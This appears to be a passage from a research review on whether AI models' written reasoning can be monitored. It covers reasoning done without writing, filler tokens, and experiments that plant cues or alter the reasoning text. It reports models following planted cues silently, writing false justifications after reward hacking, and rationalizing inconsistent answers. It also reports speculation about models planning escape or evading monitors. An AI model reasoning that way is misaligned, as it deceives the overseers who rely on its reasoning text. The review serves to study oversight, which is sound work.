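All of these figures depend on which points someone marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a point is readable. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that point alone. The other is to look at how training shaped that point, since a model that learned to imitate human text there will probably use words there as humans do.

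Sheffield and colleagues at the AI safety group Redwood Research turn the second idea into a precise rule. A point counts as readable if it meets three conditions. Pretraining must have taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, which can include code and images. The outputs must be limited to tokens that got their meaning from that pretraining. And developers must not have modified the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data. Without the last condition, a company could encode a model's activations as English words and describe the result as text.

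They also change the gates. Each one can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit may have up to 10²⁶ of them. For a standard transformer they arrive at

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where d is the length of the vectors, S is the length of the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. With the figures for Gemma 3 27B (62 layers, 5,376 numbers and 131,072 tokens) this comes to 62 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,332. That is less than half of the bound from Google DeepMind, for the same network. Sheffield and colleagues sensibly recommend that a company with a secret design report its depth as a multiple of the depth of some public model, with the same method for both.

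Under this rule, text passed between runs doesn't add depth. An agent can restart from a written summary of its work, or send written messages to other agents, and the system still has the depth of a single pass. If the agent stores vectors as memories and reads them back later, the whole chain of memories counts towards the depth.

The definition counts reasoning as readable even if reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues intend this because they want a number that a company can work out from the design and training plan before it trains a model, when nobody can know how garbled the text will become. That makes sense for an early warning, but it means a model can have low depth by this definition even when a reader can learn nothing from its text. The measure also doesn't always identify the designs that matter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open model, gets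 a high figure because of some long but very small computations, and Sheffield and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in their definition.

### The case of DiffusionGemma

The choice can matter a lot, as it does for DiffusionGemma, one of Google DeepMind's own models. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens, called the canvas, and revises the whole block until the text settles, up to 48 times, rather than writing from left to right. Between revisions it passes along the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the candidate tokens in proportion to their probabilities. A person can read the tokens but can't read the vectors at first sight.

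Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated its depth both ways. If the states between revisions are unreadable, the chain runs through all 48 revisions and the bound is 608,016, which is 28.6 times the 21,235 of its sister model, Gemma 4 26B A4B. If they are readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times. (In practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the high figure would shrink to about a third.)

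To find out which figure is more realistic, they limited the information the vectors could carry. At each position they kept only the eight most probable tokens, or only those with a probability above 3 percent, and flattened the rest. Scores on coding, mathematics and science tests stayed the same. They then examined the remaining tokens on 800 prompts from real users. With the 3 percent cutoff, most matched the word that finally appeared at that position or a nearby one, or had a similar meaning. The top-eight lists contained many tokens that made no sense, probably because the model often gave its first choice most of the probability and the other seven were arbitrary.

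This favours the lower figure, though not completely. The surviving tokens kept their exact probabilities, so they still passed on some numerical information that no reader of the words would see. Readable snapshots also don't show how one led to the next. Every position can change at each revision, and a later word can influence an earlier one, which cannot happen in an ordinary transformer. Engels and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, which their case studies have only begun to address. They still found DiffusionGemma about as easy to monitor in practice as Gemma 4, but they caution that this result depends on how this model blends its tokens and may not apply to other latent designs.

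Their table is also a reason for caution about small differences in depth. Gemma 4 26B A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had concluded that such models probably have less depth than ordinary ones, but here it has a higher bound than the larger, ordinary Gemma 4 31B, at 13,750. Both numbers are upper bounds, so the true order could be the reverse. Loose bounds could easily explain a factor of 1.5, though a factor of 28 is hard to explain that way.

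### What models can do without writing

A model's depth limits what it can compute in a single forward pass, but a trained model may use only a small part of that capacity. The direct way to measure how much it uses is to forbid written reasoning and see which problems the model can still solve.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines two stand-ins for monitorability, which are how well a model reasons without writing and how well it can control what its reasoning text looks like. Some changes of architecture improved reasoning without writing, and so did lower perplexity in the base model, meaning the model after pretraining. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

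Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next at position i, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p_i )

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, the same as if it gave eight possible tokens equal probability.

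We would expect perplexity to be connected with unwritten reasoning, because during pretraining the model has to predict each token in a single pass, and human writing often gives results without the working. A textbook may print "so x = 14" straight after the problem. A model that can solve for x within one pass will predict the "14" better, so pretraining rewards the ability to solve problems without written steps. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents evidence that base-model perplexity is strongly correlated with what the finished models can do without written reasoning. The models also differ in many other ways, but the correlation and a plausible mechanism together are fairly convincing.

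If the link is real, OpenAI's published perplexity figures help show how much of its progress came from written reasoning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that the figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Much of that progress therefore took the form of more written text. Since GPT-5.3, pretraining has been improving quickly again, and those gains happen inside the forward pass, where nobody can read the reasoning. The figures are imperfect because OpenAI changed its tokenizer along the way and used only a small amount of test text. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though thezvi doubts this.

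### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra has worried people more than any other model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the reported change of architecture, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

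OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues, who quote him, note that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models. They consider the cause of the drop in monitorability unclear, but think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of the cause.

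Outside researchers measured the result a few days after the release. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a run on 37 benchmarks in which a system prompt told the model to answer at once, without planning or checking. The model complied and produced no reasoning tokens. Some of the scores, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 28 | 92 |
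| ARC-AGI-2 (harder puzzles of the same kind) | 1 | 55 |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 64 | 89 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

The chain of lookups comes closest to a pure test of serial steps, because each lookup needs the result of the one before. Astra followed chains of up to ten without an error. Scores on Sudoku and KenKen rose little by comparison, so the improvement is very uneven. Astra's system prompt differed from GPT-5.5's, which could explain a small part of the gaps, but surely not a jump from 1 to 55.

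The researchers also estimated a time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that a model succeeds at half the time. They estimate that Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. In an earlier paper, the same team expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

This estimate is much less reliable than the scores. Astra got at least 98 percent on ten of the benchmarks, so they had too few hard questions to show where it starts to fail. The curve fitted to the real data alone gave a horizon of 2.5 hours for short answers. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, and got 18.7 minutes. When they instead left out the benchmarks on which its performance didn't vary, they got 9.2 minutes. Across the 16 benchmarks that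 individually allowed a usable estimate, the median was only two or three minutes, but this is biased downward because it leaves out the tests that Astra found easy. Despite the uncertainty about the number of minutes, there is strong evidence that a single pass now does much more than it did a year ago.

In the discussion that followed, one reader thought that even four minutes of unwritten planning was enough for a model to consider whether it wanted to escape and how to look harmless while investigating. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes was too little for real long-term planning or for evading a good monitor, if the companies were competent. Both accept the necessity argument but disagree about where dangerous tasks fall on the scale. OpenAI reasons similarly in the system card. It found no sign of Astra concealing messages in its reasoning text, and infers that the risk of evasion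 may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. But more tasks fall into that category as models become able to do more in a single pass.

### Computation over filler tokens

Text can also help a model without recording any reasoning. Researchers show this by following the question with *filler tokens*, meaningless tokens such as numbers counting upward. The model still has to answer immediately.

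Filler can't add much serial depth. Its words are fixed in advance, so they can't carry a result back to the first layer, and the extra length affects only the logarithm in the depth formula. But each filler token gives the network another position at which to compute. The network might work on different parts of the question in parallel at different positions, and the final position can combine the results.

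The Astra run included such a test. On competition mathematics, the model scored 77.1 percent with no filler tokens. Adding 10 filler tokens raised the score by 2.1 percentage points, 100 raised it by 9.5, and 500 raised it by 12.4, which removed more than half of the model's errors. The gain levelled off after that, at 11.6 points with 1,000 tokens. On the science questions, 500 tokens added 3.7 points. The model already scored 100 percent on the chain of lookups without filler. On a numerical test of strategic scheming, 10 filler tokens made the score 14.2 points worse, for no obvious reason.

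Opaque serial depth misses nearly all of this because it measures the longest chain of steps, not how much computation happens in parallel. Parallel computation also makes ordinary written reasoning harder to interpret. When a model does better after writing 500 tokens, part of the benefit may come from the results it wrote down and part from having 500 more positions to compute in, whatever the words are. Researchers can separate the two only by changing the words and checking whether the answer changes.

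## Experiments that plant a cue in the question

A log of one run doesn't show what the model would have answered to a different prompt, but researchers can find out by changing the prompt and running the model again. Much of the evidence on whether written reasoning is faithful comes from such experiments. A researcher changes a question to include a cue that shouldn't affect the answer, checks whether it does, and then reads the reasoning to see whether the model mentions the cue.

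### How the test works

The usual version has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different option, such as a line about a Stanford professor who thinks the answer is A.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer moves to the option in the cue.
4. Count how many of those cases have reasoning that mentions the cue.

If a model answers C on its own and A after reading about the professor, the professor's opinion probably caused the change, whatever the reasoning contains. It is only probable because the random draw would change some answers even if the researcher asked the same question twice. The usual correction assumes that these accidental switches spread evenly over the options. It estimates their number from the options that the cue did not point to:

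corrected rate = m / (s − r/(n − 2))

Here s is the number of answers that moved to the cued option, m is the number of those whose reasoning mentions the cue, r is the number of answers that moved to another option, and n is the number of options.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, then answers them again with a cue. It keeps its answer 700 times, switches to the cued option 220 times, and switches to one of the other two options 80 times. Those 80 switches average 40 per option, so about 40 of the 220 would probably have happened without the cue, leaving about 180 attributable to it. If the reasoning mentions the cue in 63 of the 220 cases, the raw mention rate is 63/220, or 29 percent, and the corrected rate is 63/180, or 35 percent.

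With a rate like that, a reader learns little when the reasoning doesn't mention the cue. Before reading, the reader could put the chance that the cue changed a given answer at 18 percent. Suppose the model mentions the cue only when it did change the answer. Then 937 of the 1,000 texts don't mention it, and the cue changed the answer in 117 of those, or 12.5 percent. Finding no mention of the cue therefore lowers the chance by less than a third.

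### The first results on reasoning models

Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which were not reasoning models. *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1’s Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Cornish and Rogers, 2025) describes one of the experiments, in which Turpin's team reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models gave plausible but unfaithful explanations.

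In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models using six types of cue. In some prompts, the user offered an opinion about the answer, or the transcript showed the model giving an answer earlier. Others had a black square beside the right option in every worked example, or invented metadata containing an answer. The two more worrying cues were apparently leaked code from the grading program, and a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer.

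On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25 percent of the cases where it used the cue, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent. For the group of cues that includes the unauthorized access message, the rates were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1. The texts that left out the cue were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

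Chen and colleagues thought a model might mention cues more often if it learned to rely more on its reasoning, so they trained Claude further on hard mathematics and coding problems. The rate at which it mentioned cues rose at first, by 63 percent in relative terms on one test and 41 percent on another, then levelled off at 28 and 20 percent despite much more training.

Anthropic also trained Claude in settings where the cue pointed to a wrong answer and choosing that answer earned a reward. Claude learned to choose it on more than 99 percent of prompts. In more than half of the test settings, it mentioned the cue less than 2 percent of the time. It often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead. Anthropic gives the example of a medical question about what increases the risk of cancer, with a cue that points to fish. The model writes a long argument for fish without mentioning the cue.

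This is a bad result for anyone who hopes to catch cheating by reading the reasoning, but the cheating was very easy, since a model can copy a letter from the prompt within a single forward pass. Anthropic points out that none of the questions was hard enough to require written reasoning, and that on harder tasks a model may be unable to avoid mentioning its real reasons.

### What counts as a mention

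Later work makes it hard to defend treating the figures of 25 and 39 percent as properties of the two models, though people often quote them that way.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger version of the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. He used 498 questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. He tested six cues per question, for a total of 41,832 runs. The models switched to the option in a text cue 10,276 times, and Young counted all of these without correcting for switches that would have happened by chance. The share of reasoning texts that acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the difference.

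DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, nearly double the rate that Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests three reasons: his cues were more explicit, the available version of the model may have changed, and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The judge matters a great deal. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young put the same 10,276 texts through different classifiers. A list of 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found the cue in 74.4 percent of them. When a panel of three language models checked the texts that had matched no pattern, the figure rose to 82.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the cue served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7 percent. The differences are much larger for some cues than for others:

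| Cue | Word patterns, then panel (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| The model's own earlier answer | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| Metadata | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| The grading program's expected answer | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| Answer key from unauthorized access | 88.4 | 79.4 |

For the professor's opinion, the two methods agreed on 56.5 percent of the texts. That is hardly better than luck. Because the patterns and panel approved nearly everything, the two would have agreed on 53.7 percent even if their verdicts had been unrelated. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond luck, where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by luck:

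κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. In 883 of the 885 disagreements, the patterns or the panel found an acknowledgement and Sonnet did not. Most of those 883 texts mention the professor, but Sonnet did not classify them as presenting his opinion as a reason for the answer.

The choice of classifier also changes which model looks best. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under the patterns and panel but seventh under Sonnet. Young's companion paper shows that the relative rankings are not stable across classifiers, although he writes in *Lie to Me* that they are.

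A second replication supports the suspicion about judges. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* describes a repeat of the Anthropic experiment on 30 models, which a person designed and an automated system at Redwood Research carried out. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, R1's reasoning looked far more faithful than Chen and colleagues had found. With the older Claude 3 Opus as the judge of the same transcripts, the rate came out close to theirs. In one disputed transcript, R1 works through a question about contract law, arrives at B, and adds that the metadata also gives B. The older judge counted this as relying on the cue, and the newer one did not. (The replication also found that R1 follows wrong cues far less often than Chen and colleagues reported, and nobody has explained why.)

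The judge's instructions can change the rate too. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a judge told to count every doubtful case as a failure to mention the cue, which deliberately lowers the rate.

A bare mention is enough for a security team that only needs to know that someone planted an answer in a document. Someone who wants to know why the model chose A needs more, because a text that mentions the professor but presents A as an independent conclusion is misleading if the model would have answered C without him. Sonnet's stricter test is therefore better for explanation. Under either test, a substantial share of the switched answers come with no acknowledgement, 17 percent by the patterns and panel and 30 percent by Sonnet.

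Models mention the cue much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. Young searched both for keywords and found the cue in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. He describes this as suppression, which seems too strong. Someone who asks a multiple-choice question mostly wants the letter, and a short reply leaves out nearly everything in the reasoning. The gap still matters because many products don't show users the raw reasoning.

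### When the cue is right

In its reports on some later models, Anthropic said these tests had stopped working because the models hardly used the cues any more. But in the Redwood replication, every Claude model tested still followed them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, switched to a wrong answer marked with a black square on 24 percent of the eligible questions.

*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* also found a gap that the averages had hidden: all 30 models acknowledged wrong cues more often than right ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap is an artefact. A right cue can only change an answer that was wrong at first, and models sometimes correct such answers on a second try without help, so some switches to the right answer are not caused by the cue. Sonnet 4.5 corrected itself this way about 15 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31 percent.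 The usual correction for chance misses this because it assumes that accidental switches are spread evenly across the other answers. When the paper excludes every question that the model ever solved unaided, the median gap is still 19 points. For many of the newest models, the judge could read only a summary of the reasoning, so their rates are not comparable with those of older models.

Cornish and Rogers had seen the same pattern in DeepSeek-R1. They gave it 445 logic puzzles, such as working out the order of five birds on a branch, and in one condition added a developer's note saying that the correct answer was (A). R1 mentioned the note in 283 of 299 cases (94.6 percent) when it was wrong, but in only 2 of 146 when it was right. The wrong note changed a correct answer to (A) only 31 times, and R1 acknowledged the note in 30 of those.

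R1 acknowledged the cue at rates of 39 percent, 75 percent and 97 percent in three studies. The puzzles help explain the highest rate. R1 could solve nearly all of them, so it had usually written out the right answer before it addressed the note that contradicted it. In one case it argued correctly for (B), mentioned the discrepancy, and then answered (A).

A correct note changed how R1 worked, although the answer stayed the same and R1 almost never mentioned the note in its text. Cornish and Rogers report that R1 went back to check its work in about 62 percent of the puzzles without a cue, 45 percent with a correct note, and almost 100 percent with a wrong one. This evidence is their better reply to the objection that, when the note was right, R1 had solved the puzzle itself and had nothing to report. They also argue that ignoring the note is a choice, which faithful reasoning would record.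 That asks too much, since no useful explanation lists everything that made no difference.

The standard design excludes cases in which the cue doesn't change the model's answer. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that when the cue points to a wrong answer, models keep their correct answer in 67 to 76 percent of cases, and many models don't mention the cue in those cases either.

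*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* offers a plausible explanation for the pattern. It suggests that sentences in written reasoning usually serve a purpose, and that a model leaves out information when mentioning it wouldn't help. The model would then mention a cue that contradicts its own result, because it has to resolve the contradiction, but leave out a cue that agrees with it. If this is right, written reasoning is least informative when a bias pushes the model towards an answer it can already argue for, as many real biases do.

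### Asking the model afterwards

If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a cue, a researcher can ask the model about it. Mehta (2026) did this in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, a study of 9,154 trials on 11 models in which every cue pointed to a wrong answer. In the ordinary condition, the models mentioned the cue in 20.7 percent of trials. Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them, and in 99.4 percent of trials they said they had noticed. Mehta concludes that models see the cues and choose not to report them.

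The figures support this conclusion only weakly. The 20.7 percent covers all trials, including the many where the model ignored the cue and got the question right, so it isn't comparable with the rates from Chen and colleagues or Young. Mehta concedes that the follow-up question was leading. It also came as a new turn in the same conversation, where the model could reread the original question. A reply that it noticed the tag may therefore describe the second reading rather than the first.

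Noticing a cue is also different from acting on it. In 382 of Mehta's trials, a model chose the cued answer without mentioning the cue. Mehta counts 65 of these as admissions in the follow-up and 317 as denials. These counts are hard to reconcile with the 99.4 percent figure, unless most of those models admitted seeing the cue but denied that it had influenced them. If so, asking afterwards showed that the models had noticed the cue but not whether it had influenced their answers, which matters more.

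Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. A direct instruction to look for hints and report them raised the reporting rate to 100 percent in the main experiment, but models also "reported" hints in 68.2 percent of control trials that contained none. The 68.2 percent may be too high because Mehta detected reports by searching for words such as "hint" and "metadata", so a truthful reply that there were no hints would have counted as a false alarm. The same flaw could also have inflated the 100 percent figure.

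### Cues that arrive through tools

In most of these tests the cue is in the user's message, but an agent also reads emails, documents and search results, and any of these could sway it. To study this, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) built the test described in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, called FACE-Eval. It has 5,100 samples and uses questions of opinion instead of exam questions. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the prompt contains information about the user's politics.

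They varied two things. The information came either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call, with identical wording. It was either a plain summary of what the user prefers or raw material, such as Slack messages and browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. A judge then looked for a stated decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter requirement than mentioning the cue. The main measure is

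silent adoption = F × (1 − D)

where F is the share of answers that follow the user's preference and D is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision to follow it. If half of the answers follow the preference and 40 percent of those record the decision, silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent (again with invented figures).

On all 15 open-weight models, the reasoning recorded the decision less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Silent adoption was 3 to 21 points higher with tools. Gema and colleagues also told the models to attribute information to its source, which narrowed the gap on seven models and widened it on four. On some of the seven, the gap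 narrowed mainly because silent adoption rose for the user's messages.

Coincidence may explain some of the gap. Each topic has two sides, so an answer can match the user's preference by chance, and then there is no decision to record. Gema and colleagues excluded cases where the model already took a firm view without the cue, but this removes only some of the coincidences. Answers matched the preference least often (43 percent) when the model had to infer it from a tool's output, and most often (58 percent) when the user's message stated it. If cues from tools are weaker, a larger share of the answers that match them are coincidences. Coincidence could hardly explain a gap of 77 points, but it might explain a good part of the smaller gaps.

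They also gave transcripts to another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and asked it to score how far each answer had been tailored to the user. They measured its success as the chance that it scored a tailored answer above an untailored one, so guessing would give 0.5. With the context, the answer and the reasoning, it reached 0.71 to 0.73. Removing the reasoning lowered this by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the cue came through a tool. So for this influence, the reasoning adds very little to what a capable monitor can detect from the question and the answer. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly more from the reasoning, including when the cue came through a tool.

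### Reversed questions with no cue

All of these experiments are somewhat artificial, since few people include a fake answer key in their questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without a cue. They asked whether Lota in Chile has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, and separately whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. One answer should be yes and the other no, so a model that argues for yes both times has made a mistake in at least one of them.

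They made 7,400 such pairs and collected ten answers to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the question and its reverse had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to similar questions had to lean towards yes or towards no. And the right answer to the question it did worse on had to go against that lean. These conditions exclude most random mistakes.

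In the March 2025 version of the paper, the rates were 16.3 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, 7.0 percent for ChatGPT-4o and 5.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 3.2 percent, when it could think for up to 1,024 tokens. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, its rate rose to about 7 percent, partly because it made up reasons for an answer in cases where it had declined to answer under the shorter limit. The paper's June revision reports much lower rates.

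One pair of questions asked whether one film came out before another, and then the reverse. Claude answered yes in 25 of 25 attempts to one version and 23 of 25 to the other, and it changed the release date it gave for the same film to fit each answer. Further checks showed that it didn't know the date.

Arcuschin and colleagues call this rationalization, meaning that the model leans towards an answer and then builds a case for it. They admit that different wording might instead bring up different "facts", which then lead to different answers, and in that case the reasoning would be wrong but faithful. They think the errors are too systematic for this, and the film dates do look like facts made to fit. Their highest rates need more careful interpretation. They read through 45 of the pairs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, and in 84 percent of them the model had kept its reasoning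 the same and failed to reverse the final yes or no, which looks more like a mistake at the last step than rationalization.

Reading one transcript can't reveal these failures, because each argument makes sense by itself. Someone has to ask the reverse question and compare the two arguments, and a log of ordinary use will rarely contain both.

### Does leaving out the cue make the reasoning false?

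Barez and colleagues argue in *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) that researchers should stop treating written reasoning as an explanation of how a model works. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used written reasoning presented it as a way to interpret the model. In their small sample of papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did so.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that cue tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. Every explanation leaves something out, so a text can omit the cue and still accurately describe other parts of the process. They repeated the cue test on three small models, and it marked at least 80 percent of the texts as unfaithful. They then applied tests that remove the reasoning or make the model unlearn a step of it. For some models, more than half of the texts that had failed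 the cue test passed one of these other tests.

Their other experiment is less convincing. They sampled each question 128 times and calculated the chance that at least one of k attempts mentions the cue:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts whose answer moved to the cue, and c is how many of those mention it. With a professor's opinion as the cue, the measure rose to nearly 0.9 for one model at k = 16 and stayed below 0.5 for the other two. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the reasoning had been incomplete for lack of space, but the measure has to rise with k whenever a model mentions the cue at all. A model that mentions the cue in 13 percent of attempts would reach 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89 percent, at k = 16, while a person who asks once would still have an 87 percent chance of getting a text that doesn't mention it. For the metadata and black-square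 cues, the measure barely rose with k.

In the 2026 version of the paper, which adds reasoning models, Zaman and Srivastava claim only that missing cue words don't by themselves prove the reasoning is unfaithful. They are right about this narrower point. The cue may also have worked through the reasoning, by nudging the model towards considerations that favour A, and the text would then accurately record the later steps.

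None of this helps much if the reader wants to know why the model chose A. Bürger and colleagues proposed that good reasoning text should name the key factors, and in these experiments the cue is a key factor by design, since the answer changed when the researcher added it. If a model rejected an applicant because of her age but wrote only true statements about her limited management experience, calling that explanation incomplete instead of unfaithful would not help her much in learning why she was rejected.

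The other reply to Barez and colleagues is stronger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave models questions they could not answer without a cue, and made some of the cues too complicated to use without written reasoning. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model used one of these complicated cues, its reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect this. Emmons and colleagues had found something similar with Google's Gemini models. *LLM CoTs remain monitorable* extends their test to 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple cues without acknowledging them, but this happened hardly more often than expected by chance when the cues required computation.

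This fits the necessity argument, and it explains why the discouraging results come from easy cues, since a model can copy a letter or defer to a professor without writing anything first. Cue experiments therefore give some reason to expect the text to show when a model uses information that is hard to process, but little reason to trust the text about simple biases.

How often a model follows a planted cue is a poor guide to how often it leaves the cue out of its written reasoning, and models differ on both. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports that Gemini 3 Flash followed simple cues most often but left them out only about as often as average, while GPT-5.5 left them out most often but followed them only moderately often.

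## Experiments that cut, change or resample the written reasoning

Cue experiments change the question, but researchers can also keep the question the same and change the model's written reasoning, to test whether the answer depends on it at all. If the model gives the same answer after they delete half of the reasoning or insert a mistake, the deleted or altered part probably didn't produce the answer, however sensible it looks.

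### Four ways to interfere with the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, set the pattern for most later tests. They used a model with 175 billion weights, which was not a reasoning model and typically wrote about four sentences before answering a multiple-choice question. They interfered with those sentences in four ways:

- *Stopping early.* They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer at once. If the answer already matches the one that followed the full text, the model had probably settled on it before writing the rest.
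- *Inserting a mistake.* Another model put an error into one sentence, and the original model continued from there. An unchanged answer suggests that the model was ignoring its reasoning, although it may also have noticed the error and corrected it.
- *Paraphrasing.* A model that couldn't see the question reworded the start of the reasoning, and the original model continued. A fall in accuracy would suggest that the exact wording carried information that a reader would miss.
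- *Substituting filler.* They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. If the dots helped as much as the reasoning did, the benefit would come from extra computation and not from the content.

On one algebra question, the model was clearly using its written reasoning. The question described a population where 30 percent own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2 percent. When the inserted mistake changed 24 percent to 20 percent, the model calculated 6 percent, found that this was not an option, and picked 4.67 percent.

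The results varied greatly between sets of questions. In the first two columns below, zero would mean that the interference never changed the answer, and higher scores mean the answer depended more on the written reasoning. The last column shows the gain in accuracy from reasoning, in percentage points.

| Questions | Stopping early | Inserting a mistake | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
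| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 percent of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on the school science questions. A model can also depend on its written reasoning without benefiting from it. Reasoning often changed the model's answers to the logic questions but hardly improved them, and it made the model worse at choosing how a text continues.

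Paraphrasing the written reasoning barely changed accuracy, and filler dots did not improve it. The result for dots no longer holds for the strongest models, since filler clearly helped GPT-6 Astra.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of eight question sets, written reasoning changed the answers of a 175-billion-parameter model less often than those of a 13-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, models depended less on written reasoning as they got larger and as the problems got easier. The necessity argument predicts this, because a model that can do a sum without writing out the steps has less need of them. A result for one model and task may therefore not hold for another model.

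In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) tried early stopping on newer models with 100 school mathematics problems. Reasoning changed the answer 54 percent of the time for GPT-5.2, 44 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2, 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures are weak evidence because the measurement looks faulty. Claude's figure rose to 89 percent when Mehta collected five attempts per problem instead of one, but each attempt was scored separately, so the number of attempts shouldn't affect the average.

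### Through the reasoning or around it

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, give a causal picture of what these tests are after. The prompt P can affect the answer A through the reasoning C, which they write as P → C → A, or it can affect the answer directly, P → A. They count reasoning as faithful if it meets three conditions:

- *Sufficiency:* the reasoning settles the answer, so H(A | C) is low.
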